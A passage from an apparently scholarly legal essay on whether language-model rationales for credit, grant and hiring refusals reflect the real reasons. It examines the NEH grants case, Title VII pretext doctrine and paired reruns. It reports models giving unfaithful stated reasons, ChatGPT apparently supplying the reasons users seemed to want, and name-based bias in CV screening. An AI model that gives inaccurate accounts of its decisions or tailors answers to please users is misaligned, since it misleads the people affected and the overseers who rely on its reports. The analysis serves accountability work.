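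But the commentary's other sample method compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, and lenders may use methods of their own. A lender that chose a different reference point could still comply, though it would have a weaker case that its notice served the applicant.

The law is silent on how to credit factors that work together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when an applicant has both. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The bank's procedure switches the factors from the reference applicant's values to the refused applicant's in every possible order and averages the effect of each switch. Whichever of the two linked factors switches first adds nothing and the other adds 4, so each gets an average of 2:

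| Factor | Share under the bank's procedure | Improvement from correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list the delinquency and the inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the credit bureau had misreported her use of credit, the notice would give her no reason to check for the error.

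Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails in a different case. Suppose the model applies a single penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the method attributes none of it to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that, because the rules don't specify a ranking method, a lender has to justify its choice by the purposes of the notice.

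A language model's rationale, such as "debt too high", doesn't show these choices, including who the applicant was compared with and whether the debt mattered only in combination with something else. But a lender doesn't have to use the model's words. It could change the main facts in the file one at a time, run the model repeatedly on each version, and report the changes that most improved the chance of approval. Lenders also don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so a few accurate words such as "debt ratio" are enough. The model's fluent argument has no legal value to the lender and creates more opportunities for error.

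### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, issued a circular in 2022 confirming that lenders must give accurate reasons even when a complex algorithm makes the decision. In 2023 it issued another on the use of its sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page shows that it withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents.

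The withdrawals removed the regulator's clearest statement on algorithms, but the duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the statute and the regulation. A lender that can't determine why its model refused someone is in the same legal position as before, though it may be less worried about enforcement.

The CFPB then amended Regulation B in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The rule removed the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group without sufficient justification. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change, lists section 1002.9, on adverse action notices, among the provisions the rule left untouched (*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, 2026). Shanklin and colleagues also report that the notification requirements remain in place. Fair housing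 groups have sued to have the rule vacated.

Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion breaks the law if it is a proxy that someone designed or applied "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on a protected characteristic. This excludes most proxies a language model might pick up from its training data, because nobody at the bank intended them. Suppose a model marks down career gaps and so refuses more women. The notice can cite the gap accurately, and a woman who understands exactly what happened may still have no federal claim under Regulation B. NCLC notes that she might have a claim under state law, or under the Fair Housing Act if the loan is a mortgage.

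The change makes faithful notices more important. The discrimination that remains unlawful under the regulation is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, which is the kind the notice requirement was mainly meant to discourage. Rationales that leave out such characteristics are therefore least useful against the discrimination that the remaining rules prohibit.

### Europe's rights to an explanation

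European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment.

The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company believes an explanation would expose trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs her rights against the company's.

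The words "actually applied" rule out an account that is merely plausible, as "actually considered" does in American credit law. An explanation based on different data, as the court suggested, can also be tested. A company could tell an applicant that the system would have approved her with a debt ratio below 40%, and anyone with access to the system could check. But the company shouldn't ask the model for that figure, because Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found that models tend to understate the change needed.

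This right covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can't always avoid it by having a person make the final decision, because the court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it. But the right probably doesn't cover decisions by a recruiter who genuinely weighs a model's advice against the CV.

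Article 86 of the EU's AI Act reaches further in this respect. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a person makes the decision. The list includes systems for recruitment, credit scoring, university admission and emergency triage. Anyone significantly harmed by the decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

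That wording leaves open the questions that Shanklin and colleagues found in American law, and it includes no sample methods like the commentary's. An organisation might satisfy the part about the system's role by disclosing that a model ranked the applicants and a recruiter chose from the top ten. The main elements of the decision are harder to explain, since the recruiter may know them only from the model's rationale.

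These provisions were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's amendments to the act move the main rules for such systems to 2 December 2027. The postponed sections define and regulate high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it may formally apply already, but it is hard to see how anyone could rely on it before the definition it depends on takes effect.

### Rejected job applicants in the United States

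No general federal law requires American employers to tell applicants why they were rejected. Employers may not discriminate, but an applicant who suspects discrimination usually has to bring a complaint before the employer must explain anything, so Darnell Wright might never see the words "limited depth".

Background checks are a partial exception. An employer that rejects someone because of a report from an outside agency must notify the applicant and provide a copy of the report, but it doesn't have to list its reasons. In 2024 the CFPB issued a circular on how these rules apply to algorithmic scores that employers buy from other companies. It also withdrew that circular in May 2025.

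Colorado's 2024 AI act would have gone further by requiring a company that used AI in an adverse decision about a job, a loan or a school place to disclose the principal reasons, including how and how much the system contributed. Legislators postponed the act's start from February to June 2026 and then began replacing it with a narrower one. The original wording shows how a state could draft such a duty, but it may not be the current rule.

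Employers often have no duty to give applicants reasons, so an employer that sends them a model's rationale may be creating evidence that it would not otherwise have had to produce. A cautious lawyer might advise it to send nothing, which would protect applicants from misleading reasons but also deprive them of accurate ones.

### The humanities grants

A dispute over government grants shows what can happen when a model's short rationales reach a court. In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars and institutions. In May 2026, Judge McMahon ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that the officials behind them had no authority to make them.

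Those officials were Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body that President Trump created in 2025 to cut spending. NEH staff had already rated grants by their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). For grants that the staff had marked "not applicable", Fox pasted each short description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and give a brief explanation, in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood it. Neither man read the grant applications.

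The wording "relate at all" made a yes more likely, and ChatGPT found connections almost anywhere. It classified the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany as DEI on the grounds that the project celebrated the architecture and culture of the period. It also classified a plan to digitise old Boston Pops concerts as DEI, on the grounds that it would share "valuable cultural heritage". McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that the users wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied those reasons.

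Fox copied these rationales into the spreadsheets he used to select grants for cancellation. He sent the spreadsheets to NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, without revealing where the rationales came from. McDonald read them as reasons and found that some made no sense. He wrote to Fox recommending that grants continue where the rationale showed no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh rejected this.

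DOGE gave the grantees a different explanation in a form letter sent under McDonald's name. The letter said that the grant "no longer effectuates the agency's needs and priorities" and "materially fails to comply" with its terms, and it cited an executive order on shrinking the federal bureaucracy. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. McMahon found that nobody had checked whether individual grantees had complied with their terms.

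The real process came out only because the grantees sued. The government first produced 27 documents as its complete record, but none of them showed how it had chosen the grants. After McMahon ordered it to supplement the record, it produced about 3,700 more, including the spreadsheets. She relied on a 2019 Supreme Court decision that requires federal agencies to give "genuine justifications" that courts and the public can examine. That requirement comes from administrative law, so it doesn't bind a private bank or employer.

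### How the court used the rationales

McMahon treated the rationales as evidence of why the government had cancelled the grants. Her ruling on free speech didn't depend on whether a project had anything to do with DEI, because the government had acted on the belief that it did. The spreadsheets recorded that belief in a column headed "DEI Rationale".

McMahon also used the rationales to show discrimination by race, religion and sex. One rationale, for a film about the Colfax Massacre of 1873, was that the film explored an event that "significantly impacted Black civil rights". She concluded that ChatGPT had classified hundreds of grants as DEI solely because they involved a protected trait.

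The rationales are not enough to support this as a claim about what produced ChatGPT's answers. But the claim that mattered was about Fox, the official who used those answers, and the evidence for that claim was much better. He had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal" and "gay". When asked under oath why the film counted as DEI, he answered, "It's focused on a singular race." He had therefore confirmed that race was his reason, even if ChatGPT had produced its answer for some other reason.

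McMahon also compared two projects about veterans. ChatGPT said yes to a discussion series on Chinese American veterans and no to a project in which veterans and others in West Texas would read war literature. Its stated reason for the no was that the project "focuses on veterans". McMahon attributed the different answers to ethnicity. The projects also differed in their activities and in the wording of their descriptions, so they are not a true counterfactual pair. A cleaner test would have removed "Chinese American" from the first description and run the same prompt many times.

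DOGE would probably have cancelled most of the grants it labelled as DEI even without the label. It put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. It had labelled 1,057 as DEI, and Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI couldn't be on the list to keep. If so, DOGE cancelled all of the labelled grants and about 420 of the 460 unlabelled ones, or 91%.

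This is a rough calculation, because DOGE widened its criteria over time and might have stopped earlier without the labels. McMahon nevertheless wrote that the 1,057 grants ended because of the DEI label alone. The documents, testimony and government admissions support the view that officials acted on the label, but they don't show that a different answer from ChatGPT would have saved many grants. Officials can act on one reason even when another would have led to the same result. Here the other reason was the grants' association with the previous administration, and McMahon held that ground unconstitutional too.

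### Does issuing a reason make it the real one?

The government argued that any discrimination in the classifications came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and used the answers, and the government could not point to any case in which Fox had disagreed with a rationale and spared the grant. She wrote that such classifications, when officials adopt them, are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

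This supports the view that an organisation makes a model's rationale its own by issuing it. Organisations have long treated employees' drafts the same way. If a junior employee drafts a refusal and a manager signs it, the employer can't later disown the letter on the grounds that someone else chose the words. If a model's text were exempt, an organisation could avoid responsibility for its reasons by having a model write them.

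The competing view, which American credit law takes, is that a reason counts only if it helped produce the decision. A bank that signs a notice citing "short employment history" is responsible for that statement, but signing it doesn't make employment history a factor in the model's decision.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Whoever adopts a reason must answer for it, but judging whether the reason is true still requires evidence of what drove the decision. McMahon's ruling needed both adoption and evidence, since she attributed the rationales to the government because DOGE had adopted them and treated them as good evidence of its motives because DOGE had acted on them. Nothing in her reasoning suggests that DOGE made the form letters true by sending them.

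A reason given by a model can become the true reason for a decision if a person takes the decision again on that basis. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan because the application is informally written, but gives the debt ratio as its reason. A loan officer checks the ratio, finds that it is 48% against the bank's limit of 45%, and refuses the loan because it exceeds the limit. The debt ratio is now the officer's reason, even though the informal writing drove the model's recommendation.

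That works only if the officer applies the limit to everyone. If she checks only the files the model recommends refusing and approves the rest, an applicant with the same debts as someone she refused, but more formal prose, will get the loan. Her reason is sincere and she did act on it, but writing style determined whose debts she checked. To make the stated reason the real one, the bank would have to check the recommended approvals against the same limit.

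### What reasons are for

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, ask whether explanations from AI systems can serve the purposes for which the law requires reasons. They identify four: improving the decision, supporting due process, showing that a human exercised judgement, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. Most of these depend on how giving reasons affects a human decision-maker. A judge who has to write an opinion may discover that the argument doesn't work and change the ruling, but an explanation generated for the applicant puts no such pressure on anyone.

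They conclude that these explanations fail at the first three purposes and do very well at the fourth. They worry about this combination because a convincing explanation can lead people to accept a decision they should challenge.

Their argument is strong for a rationale that nobody checks, but it is too pessimistic about due process. A refused borrower who learns that her reported debts counted against her can check the report, find any error and ask the lender to reconsider. She needs the reason to be accurate, and it makes little difference whether a person struggled over it. In the humanities grantees' case, people made the decision and approved the letter, but the letter gave the grantees nothing they could use to contest it.

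## How does employment discrimination law treat a false reason written by a model?

Even if an American employer does not owe a rejected applicant an explanation, it will usually have to give one if the applicant sues for discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to refuse someone a job because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Because employers rarely admit to this, courts developed a test of whether the employer's stated reason is the real one. The test assumes that the employer knows why it acted and may be lying about it, but the employer may not know if a language model wrote the reason.

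### Three steps and one rejected applicant

The test comes from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1973. *Stripping Title VII Down to Its Bare Essentials* (Corbett, 2025) sets out its steps. The applicant first presents evidence of a basic (prima facie) case of discrimination. The employer then produces evidence of a legitimate reason for the rejection. Finally, the applicant can try to show that this reason is a pretext.

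Suppose Darnell Wright, who is Black, sues an employer whose model rejected his CV and gave "limited depth" as the reason. A recruiter saw that phrase beside his name and sent the rejection without opening the file.

Wright must first show that he applied for an open job, met its requirements and was rejected in circumstances that suggest discrimination. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the Supreme Court called this burden "not onerous". Evidence that the employer interviewed white applicants with similar experience would probably be enough, though Wright may need the court's help to identify them.

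The employer's burden is also light. Under *Burdine*, it has to produce evidence of a reason specific enough for Wright to answer, but it doesn't have to persuade the court that the reason is true, because the burden of persuasion stays with Wright. "Limited depth" might still be too vague. In *Chapman v. AI Transport* (2000), which did not involve artificial intelligence, a federal appeals court held that a subjective reason is acceptable only if the employer gives a reasonably specific factual basis for it. The recruiter, who never read Wright's CV, would have to explain what it lacked.

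If the employer gets past that, Wright has to attack the reason. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Ohio, described three ways to do so in *Manzer v. Diamond Shamrock* (1994). Each calls for different evidence:

| What Wright tries to show | Evidence he could use |
|---|---|
| "Limited depth" has no basis in fact | His CV and the job requirements |
| It didn't actually lead to the rejection | Reruns of the model with his CV changed |
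| It wasn't enough to reject other people | Accepted applicants with no more depth than his |

The middle row is a question about faithfulness, and it matters most for vague rationales like this one.

### What a jury may infer from a false reason

Showing that the employer's reason is false doesn't guarantee that the employee wins. Melvin Hicks was a Black shift commander at a halfway house in Missouri, and his employer demoted and then fired him. The trial judge didn't believe the employer's reasons, but thought the campaign against Hicks might have been personal, not racial. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that disbelief of the employer's reasons permits a finding of discrimination but doesn't require one. Wright therefore has to convince the jury that the stated reason was false and that race was the real reason.

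In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products, Inc.* (2000), the US Supreme Court considered how much proof that an employer's stated reason is false helps to prove discrimination. Sanderson fired Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old factory supervisor, supposedly for keeping poor attendance records. He produced evidence that his records were accurate, and a jury found that the company had fired him because of his age. An appeals court threw out the verdict for lack of proof that age was the reason, but the Supreme Court restored it.

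The US Supreme Court gave two reasons why a false explanation can be persuasive evidence of discrimination. The employer may be "dissembling to cover up a discriminatory purpose". The employer is also in the best position to know its actual reason, so if its explanation fails, discrimination may be the most likely alternative. But proof that the explanation is false won't always be enough. An employer can still win if, for example, the evidence clearly shows some other lawful reason.

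Both arguments are weaker when a model wrote the explanation. The employer may not know what produced the output, and a model can write an inaccurate reason for a decision that had nothing to do with race.

A false reason is weaker evidence of racial discrimination when the decision-maker often gives false reasons for other rejections too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in five rejections like Wright's is discriminatory, so the odds of discrimination are 1 to 4. If human managers give a false reason for 80% of discriminatory rejections and 10% of others, a false reason raises the odds eightfold, to 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. If a model gives a false reason for 80% of discriminatory rejections and 60% of others, a false reason multiplies the odds by only 1.33, and the probability rises from 20% to 25%.

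An employer could make this argument to a jury, but it would have to admit that its screening software routinely gives false reasons. If the employer then offered a new reason for rejecting Wright, the change would itself be evidence of pretext.

A false reason can also hide a lawful one. Suppose reruns show that the model rejects Wright's CV under any name because of its two-column layout. The stated reason, "limited depth", is then false, and rejecting a good engineer over layout is foolish, but Wright loses his disparate treatment claim because the model didn't reject him for his race.

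In *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers*, Creel and Rynarzewska expect *Reeves* to hurt employers. They write that employers will usually argue that they didn't know the tool was biased. They conclude that jurors may not believe this defence, citing surveys in which more than eight in ten Americans worry about bias in AI hiring decisions.

They are probably right about the jurors, but their legal inference is doubtful. "We didn't know" is not the employer's reason for rejecting Wright. If a jury disbelieves that claim, it has found that the employer knew about a risk of bias, but knowing that a practice harms a group is not the same as intending the harm.

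### Whose reason was it?

Whether the model's unfaithful reason makes the employer's reason false depends on what the recruiter did. If she had read Wright's CV and rejected him for limited depth, limited depth would have become her own reason.

In this case she didn't read it. She rejected him because the software had, so if she testifies that she rejected him for limited depth, her testimony is false. A well-advised employer would instead say that it rejects everyone the software rejects, which is true and sounds neutral. Wright would then have to show that the software's decision depended on his race.

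Wright's best argument is that the employer chose the tool, accepted its reason and sent out the rejection, so the employer can't disown that reason once someone disproves it. The court in the humanities grants case rejected a similar attempt to blame ChatGPT, though under constitutional law. Under a Connecticut law in force since October 2026, using automated hiring technology is no defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

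The employer's best reply is that a pretext is a lie and nobody at the company lied, because the recruiter repeated what the software had written and had no reason to doubt it.

*Hicks* allows both arguments. The employer may be unable to rely on a reason that turns out to be false, but the jury may still decide that the falsehood shows little about race.

### An honest belief in a false reason

Many federal appeals courts apply an "honest belief" rule, under which an employer that sincerely believed its reason is not liable merely because the reason was wrong. In the typical case, an employer fires a worker for theft after a mistaken investigation. Title VII forbids discrimination but does not forbid bad judgement, and an employer that fired the worker because it honestly thought he was a thief didn't fire him for his race.

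A recruiter who trusted the model seems to fit this rule well. But some courts require more than sincerity. Since *Smith v. Chrysler* (1998), the Sixth Circuit has asked whether the employer reasonably relied on particular facts it had at the time. A two-word rationale is hardly a particular fact, and the recruiter could have opened the CV but didn't.

Wright also has an answer that doesn't depend on how diligent the recruiter was. The rule concerns mistakes about the employee. The recruiter may honestly believe that Wright lacks depth, but her only basis is the software's output, which may have included that phrase because of his name. Her sincerity shows that she didn't knowingly discriminate, but it doesn't rule out that race played a part before the file reached her.

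The rule has critics even in ordinary cases, because judges often use it to end a lawsuit before trial, although a jury should decide whether the employer was honest. With models, the rule also discourages testing, because an employer that finds that names shift its software's results can no longer claim to trust the software innocently. Requiring reasonable reliance reduces that problem, since a court may find it unreasonable to use an untested tool on thousands of applicants.

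### A biased adviser with no motive

Courts already have a doctrine, the "cat's paw" theory, for bias that enters before the final decision. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), two supervisors who were hostile to a technician's service in the Army Reserve made accusations against him, and a human resources executive who didn't share their hostility fired him partly because of those accusations. The Supreme Court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of bias, intends the act to lead to a firing or other harm, and the act is a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of that harm. The executive's review of the technician's file didn't automatically relieve the employer of liability.

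The causal part of this test fits hiring software well. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations, some with recommendations from a simulated AI system that favoured one racial group. People working alone, or with a neutral system, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the system favoured a group, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed biased recommendations that they considered poor or unimportant. Given these results, an employer would struggle to argue that a recruiter's freedom to disagree makes the software's influence irrelevant.

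*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) cites *Staub* to argue that a biased recommendation remains actionable when a person approves it. This is right about causation but omits the other two conditions in *Staub*. The supervisors in that case disliked the technician's military service and wanted to get rid of him, whereas a model that writes "limited depth" has no wish to keep Wright out.

The best argument for extending the theory is that the statute prohibits decisions made "because of" race and doesn't mention hostility. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a city department made women pay more into their pensions because women live longer on average. The department wasn't hostile to women, and its figures were accurate, but the Supreme Court still found sex discrimination. A model that gives the same CV a lower score under a Black-sounding name resembles a pension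 table with separate rates by race, and an employer who uses it is treating people differently by race.

The employer's best answer is that the department in *Manhart* knew its table had a column for women, while nobody decided to put race into the model's judgement and nobody at the company knew it was there. Courts have long required intent for disparate treatment, and they allow disparate impact claims to deal with unintended harm.

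Judge Rita Lin raised a version of this problem in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over widely used hiring software. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) records her hypothetical, in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that rejects every graduate of a historically Black college, but the employers don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would fail unless the employer knew. Lin concluded that nobody would then be liable unless the law could treat the vendor as the employer's agent, and she held that it could.

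Her solution works because the vendor in her example knows about the bias. If the bias came from training data and the vendor knew no more about it than the employer did, making the vendor an agent only adds another defendant who lacked intent. Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims against Workday because the complaint alleged, at most, that the company was aware of discriminatory effects. She did not decide whether proof that a model reacts to race itself would be enough to show intent.

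### Would another name have changed the outcome?

Experiments with counterfactual pairs fit the causation part of the law best. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that a but-for test directs courts to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". A model can be tested this way by giving it Wright's CV under the name Daniel, but a person who has already rejected an applicant can't judge the same CV again with a fresh mind.

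The fit is still imperfect. *Bostock* concerned employers who had knowingly acted on a trait, so it does not remove the need for intent.

Because the model's answers vary between runs, but-for causation also becomes a matter of probability. Let *r* be the share of runs in which the model rejects Wright's CV under his own name, and *s* the share in which it rejects the CV as Daniel's. The chance that the name made the difference to the one rejection he received is at least:

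(*r* − *s*) / *r*

If the model rejects Darnell 60 times in 100 and Daniel 40 times, at least 20 of Darnell's 60 rejections must be due to the name, or one in three. The true share could be higher, because the name may also have helped him on some runs, and each of those would hide another rejection that it caused. A civil plaintiff has to show that a fact is more likely than not:

| Rejected as Darnell | Rejected as Daniel | Minimum chance that the name made the difference |
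|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 4% |
| 60% | 40% | 33% |
| 60% | 25% | 58% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

The minimum exceeds 50% only if the name more than doubles the rejection rate. Courts have used a similar doubling rule in toxic chemical cases where a plaintiff has no other way to show that the chemical caused his illness. The gap in the first row is about the size of the racial gaps in many recent hiring audits. A gap that small could keep thousands of applicants from getting an interview without any one of them being able to prove that the name was the reason.

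Since 1991, Title VII has offered an easier standard, under which an applicant needs to show only that race was a "motivating factor", even if other factors also counted. If the employer proves that it would have rejected him anyway, he can't recover damages or get the job, but the employer has still broken the law. This standard also covers rationales that are true but incomplete. If Wright's experience and his name both counted against him, the employer can't escape liability by showing that "limited depth" was accurate.

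Wright would argue that his name was a motivating factor because it lowered his chance on every run. The employer would reply that the name may have made no difference on the run that mattered, and that software has no motives for a factor to influence. Age claims and claims under Section 1981, an older law against racial discrimination, don't get the easier standard. They require but-for causation.

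### Rerunning the applicant's file

Paired reruns could supply both findings that *Hicks* requires. Wright's expert would test the stated reason by adding several years of relevant experience to the CV and running it again under Wright's name. If the model still rejects him about as often, limited depth probably wasn't why it rejected him. The expert would test for race by changing the name and keeping the original experience.

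To reproduce the original conditions, the reruns must use the same model version, the full prompt with its job description and screening rules, the text the software extracted from the CV, the settings that control randomness, and any cut-off score. If the tool ranks applicants against each other, the reruns must also include the other applicants' files.

Much of this evidence may disappear early. Creel and Rynarzewska note that someone complaining under Title VII has 180 days, or 300 in many states, to file a charge with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), and the lawsuit comes later. Providers may replace a model several times in that period. Wright's lawyer would need to demand early that the employer keep its prompts and logs, and even then the employer can't preserve a model that belongs to another company.

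*Mobley* shows how hard it can be for plaintiffs to get evidence about a screening tool. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the customers own the data and Workday's contracts bar it from freely accessing their accounts. The court also held that Workday's bias tests of one tool were privileged, since its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Applicants may therefore lack the employers' data if they sue the vendor, or the vendor's model if they sue the employer. *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making in Employment* (Alcorn, 2026) proposes making defendants disclose and validate more once plaintiffs have shown a significant disparity.

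Rerunning one person's file is easier when the tool scores each CV separately, because it doesn't require anyone else's data, but it does take many runs. If the model rejects the CV in 60 of 100 runs under the name Darnell and 25 of 100 under Daniel, the rejection rate is 2.4 times as high for Darnell. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.5, so the true ratio may be less than double. With 500 runs under each name and the same percentages, the interval narrows to between 2.0 and 2.8.

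Judges admit expert evidence only if the method is reliable. The employer would probably object that the name swap changed more than race, that the tested model was a later version, or that the two results differed by chance. Testing several names for each group, running the unchanged file repeatedly, and agreeing on the number of runs beforehand would answer most of these objections.

A test on thousands of other CVs is also relevant, but it proves less about Wright. In *McDonnell Douglas*, the Supreme Court allowed statistics about an employer's general practice as evidence of pretext. Such statistics make Wright's account more believable, but he may be one of the many applicants whose names didn't change their results.

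Employers can use reruns too. If the model rejects Wright's CV on every run under twenty different names, that is strong evidence that his name didn't cause the rejection, even if the reason the model gave was wrong.

### When the rejected applicant is a white man

In an experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected a CV from Todd Baker but accepted the same CV from Tamika Williams. In several parts of the country, Baker would once have had a harder case than Wright, because some appeals courts required plaintiffs from majority groups to show "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. Corbett explains that such plaintiffs typically needed either statistics showing a pattern of discrimination or proof that a member of the relevant minority had made the decision.

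The US Supreme Court abolished that requirement in *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025). Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said her employer had passed her over for a promotion in favour of a lesbian and then given her old job to a gay man. The Court held unanimously that Title VII protects "any individual" and sets no higher standard for members of a majority.

This matters for language models because many recent audits found small preferences for women and Black candidates. Under the old rule, Baker could hardly have shown that a member of a minority made a model's decision, so he would have needed statistics about the model before his case could begin. Now he can start with the same simple showing as Wright. The later steps are no easier for him, and the problem of intent is the same. If training against discrimination overcorrected, the developer may have meant to make the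 model fairer, which is different from intending to reject Baker.

### Doubts about the test itself

*Ames* also added to doubts about the three-step test. The US Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the test applies at summary judgment, when a judge can end a case before trial if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote that the test has no basis in the text of Title VII and invited a challenge to the test. Corbett disputes part of his account, noting that the Court has tolerated the test's use at summary judgment for decades, but agrees that it often makes plaintiffs prove too much too soon.

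The law firm Constangy reports in *The erosion of McDonnell Douglas* that the Court has since declined to hear one such challenge. The firm also describes a decision by the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. That court reversed a judge for concentrating on whether the employer's explanation was false instead of looking at all the evidence, including the timing, departures from normal procedure and the treatment of comparable employees.

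That approach would suit model-written reasons better. Wright wouldn't have to disprove a phrase as vague as "limited depth" before a jury could consider his reruns. He could present evidence that his name changed the result, and the jury would weigh the false reason alongside it. Corbett expects that more cases would reach trial or settle if the Court dropped the test.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most prominent American lawsuit over hiring software largely avoids these problems, because it doesn't depend on anyone's stated reason. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday, not the employers. The main rulings so far are:

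| Date | What Judge Lin decided |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | The disparate-impact claims can proceed against Workday as the employers' agent, but not the claims of intentional discrimination |
| May 2025 | Applicants aged 40 and over can join the age claim as a group, on a preliminary basis |
| March 2026 | Federal age discrimination law allows disparate-impact claims by job applicants |
| June 2026 | Most of the amended complaint survives, including claims under California law |
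| July 2026 | Workday can't appeal immediately on the age question |

The June ruling allowed the plaintiffs to continue with their claim that the software can screen out people with disabilities through proxies such as gaps in employment (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates. The plaintiffs have asked to represent much larger classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

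Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's arguments that employers made the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined the case. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes at 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison is less informative than it seems, because most applications are rejected at any employer. The useful figure would be the difference in rejection rates between older and younger applicants at each set of employers, but Workday says the data obtained in the case don't include age.

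A disparate-impact claim requires a significant disparity, a specific practice, and proof that the practice caused the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as necessary for the business. The claim doesn't depend on motive or on the accuracy of any explanation, so *Mobley* could establish that vendors are liable for biased screening without any ruling on whether a model's stated reason was true.

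The federal government has withdrawn from this kind of case. In January 2025 the EEOC took down its guidance on AI in hiring, and in April an executive order made disparate-impact enforcement a low priority for agencies. Applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, but they now have to find the money and the evidence themselves. If Congress or the Supreme Court abolished these claims, people harmed by biased software would have to prove disparate treatment, which is hard mainly because a model has no motive.

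### The burden of proof in Europe

Under European Union law, once an applicant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to prove that it didn't discriminate. An American employer only has to produce a reason, and the applicant still has to persuade the jury.

It is hard for a European applicant to reach that point without information. Galina Meister, a systems engineer born in Russia, applied twice for the same software job at a German company, which rejected her both times without an interview or an explanation. She wanted to see the file of the person it had hired. In *Meister* (case C-415/10, 2012), the EU Court of Justice held that she had no right to that information. But it also held that both the company's refusal to disclose anything and its failure to interview her when her qualifications matched the job could count towards a presumption of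 discrimination.

*Meister* concerned an employer's silence, so it doesn't settle how courts should treat a false reason. If an employer tells an applicant she was rejected for "limited depth", but rerunning the model shows that depth made no difference to the decision, a court could reasonably treat that reason as no better than silence, because she still can't tell why she was rejected.

In *Danfoss* (1989), the court considered a pay system that employees couldn't understand. It held that if women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system didn't discriminate. By analogy, applicants might be able to rely on a group difference in an opaque model's decisions without identifying the criterion behind it.

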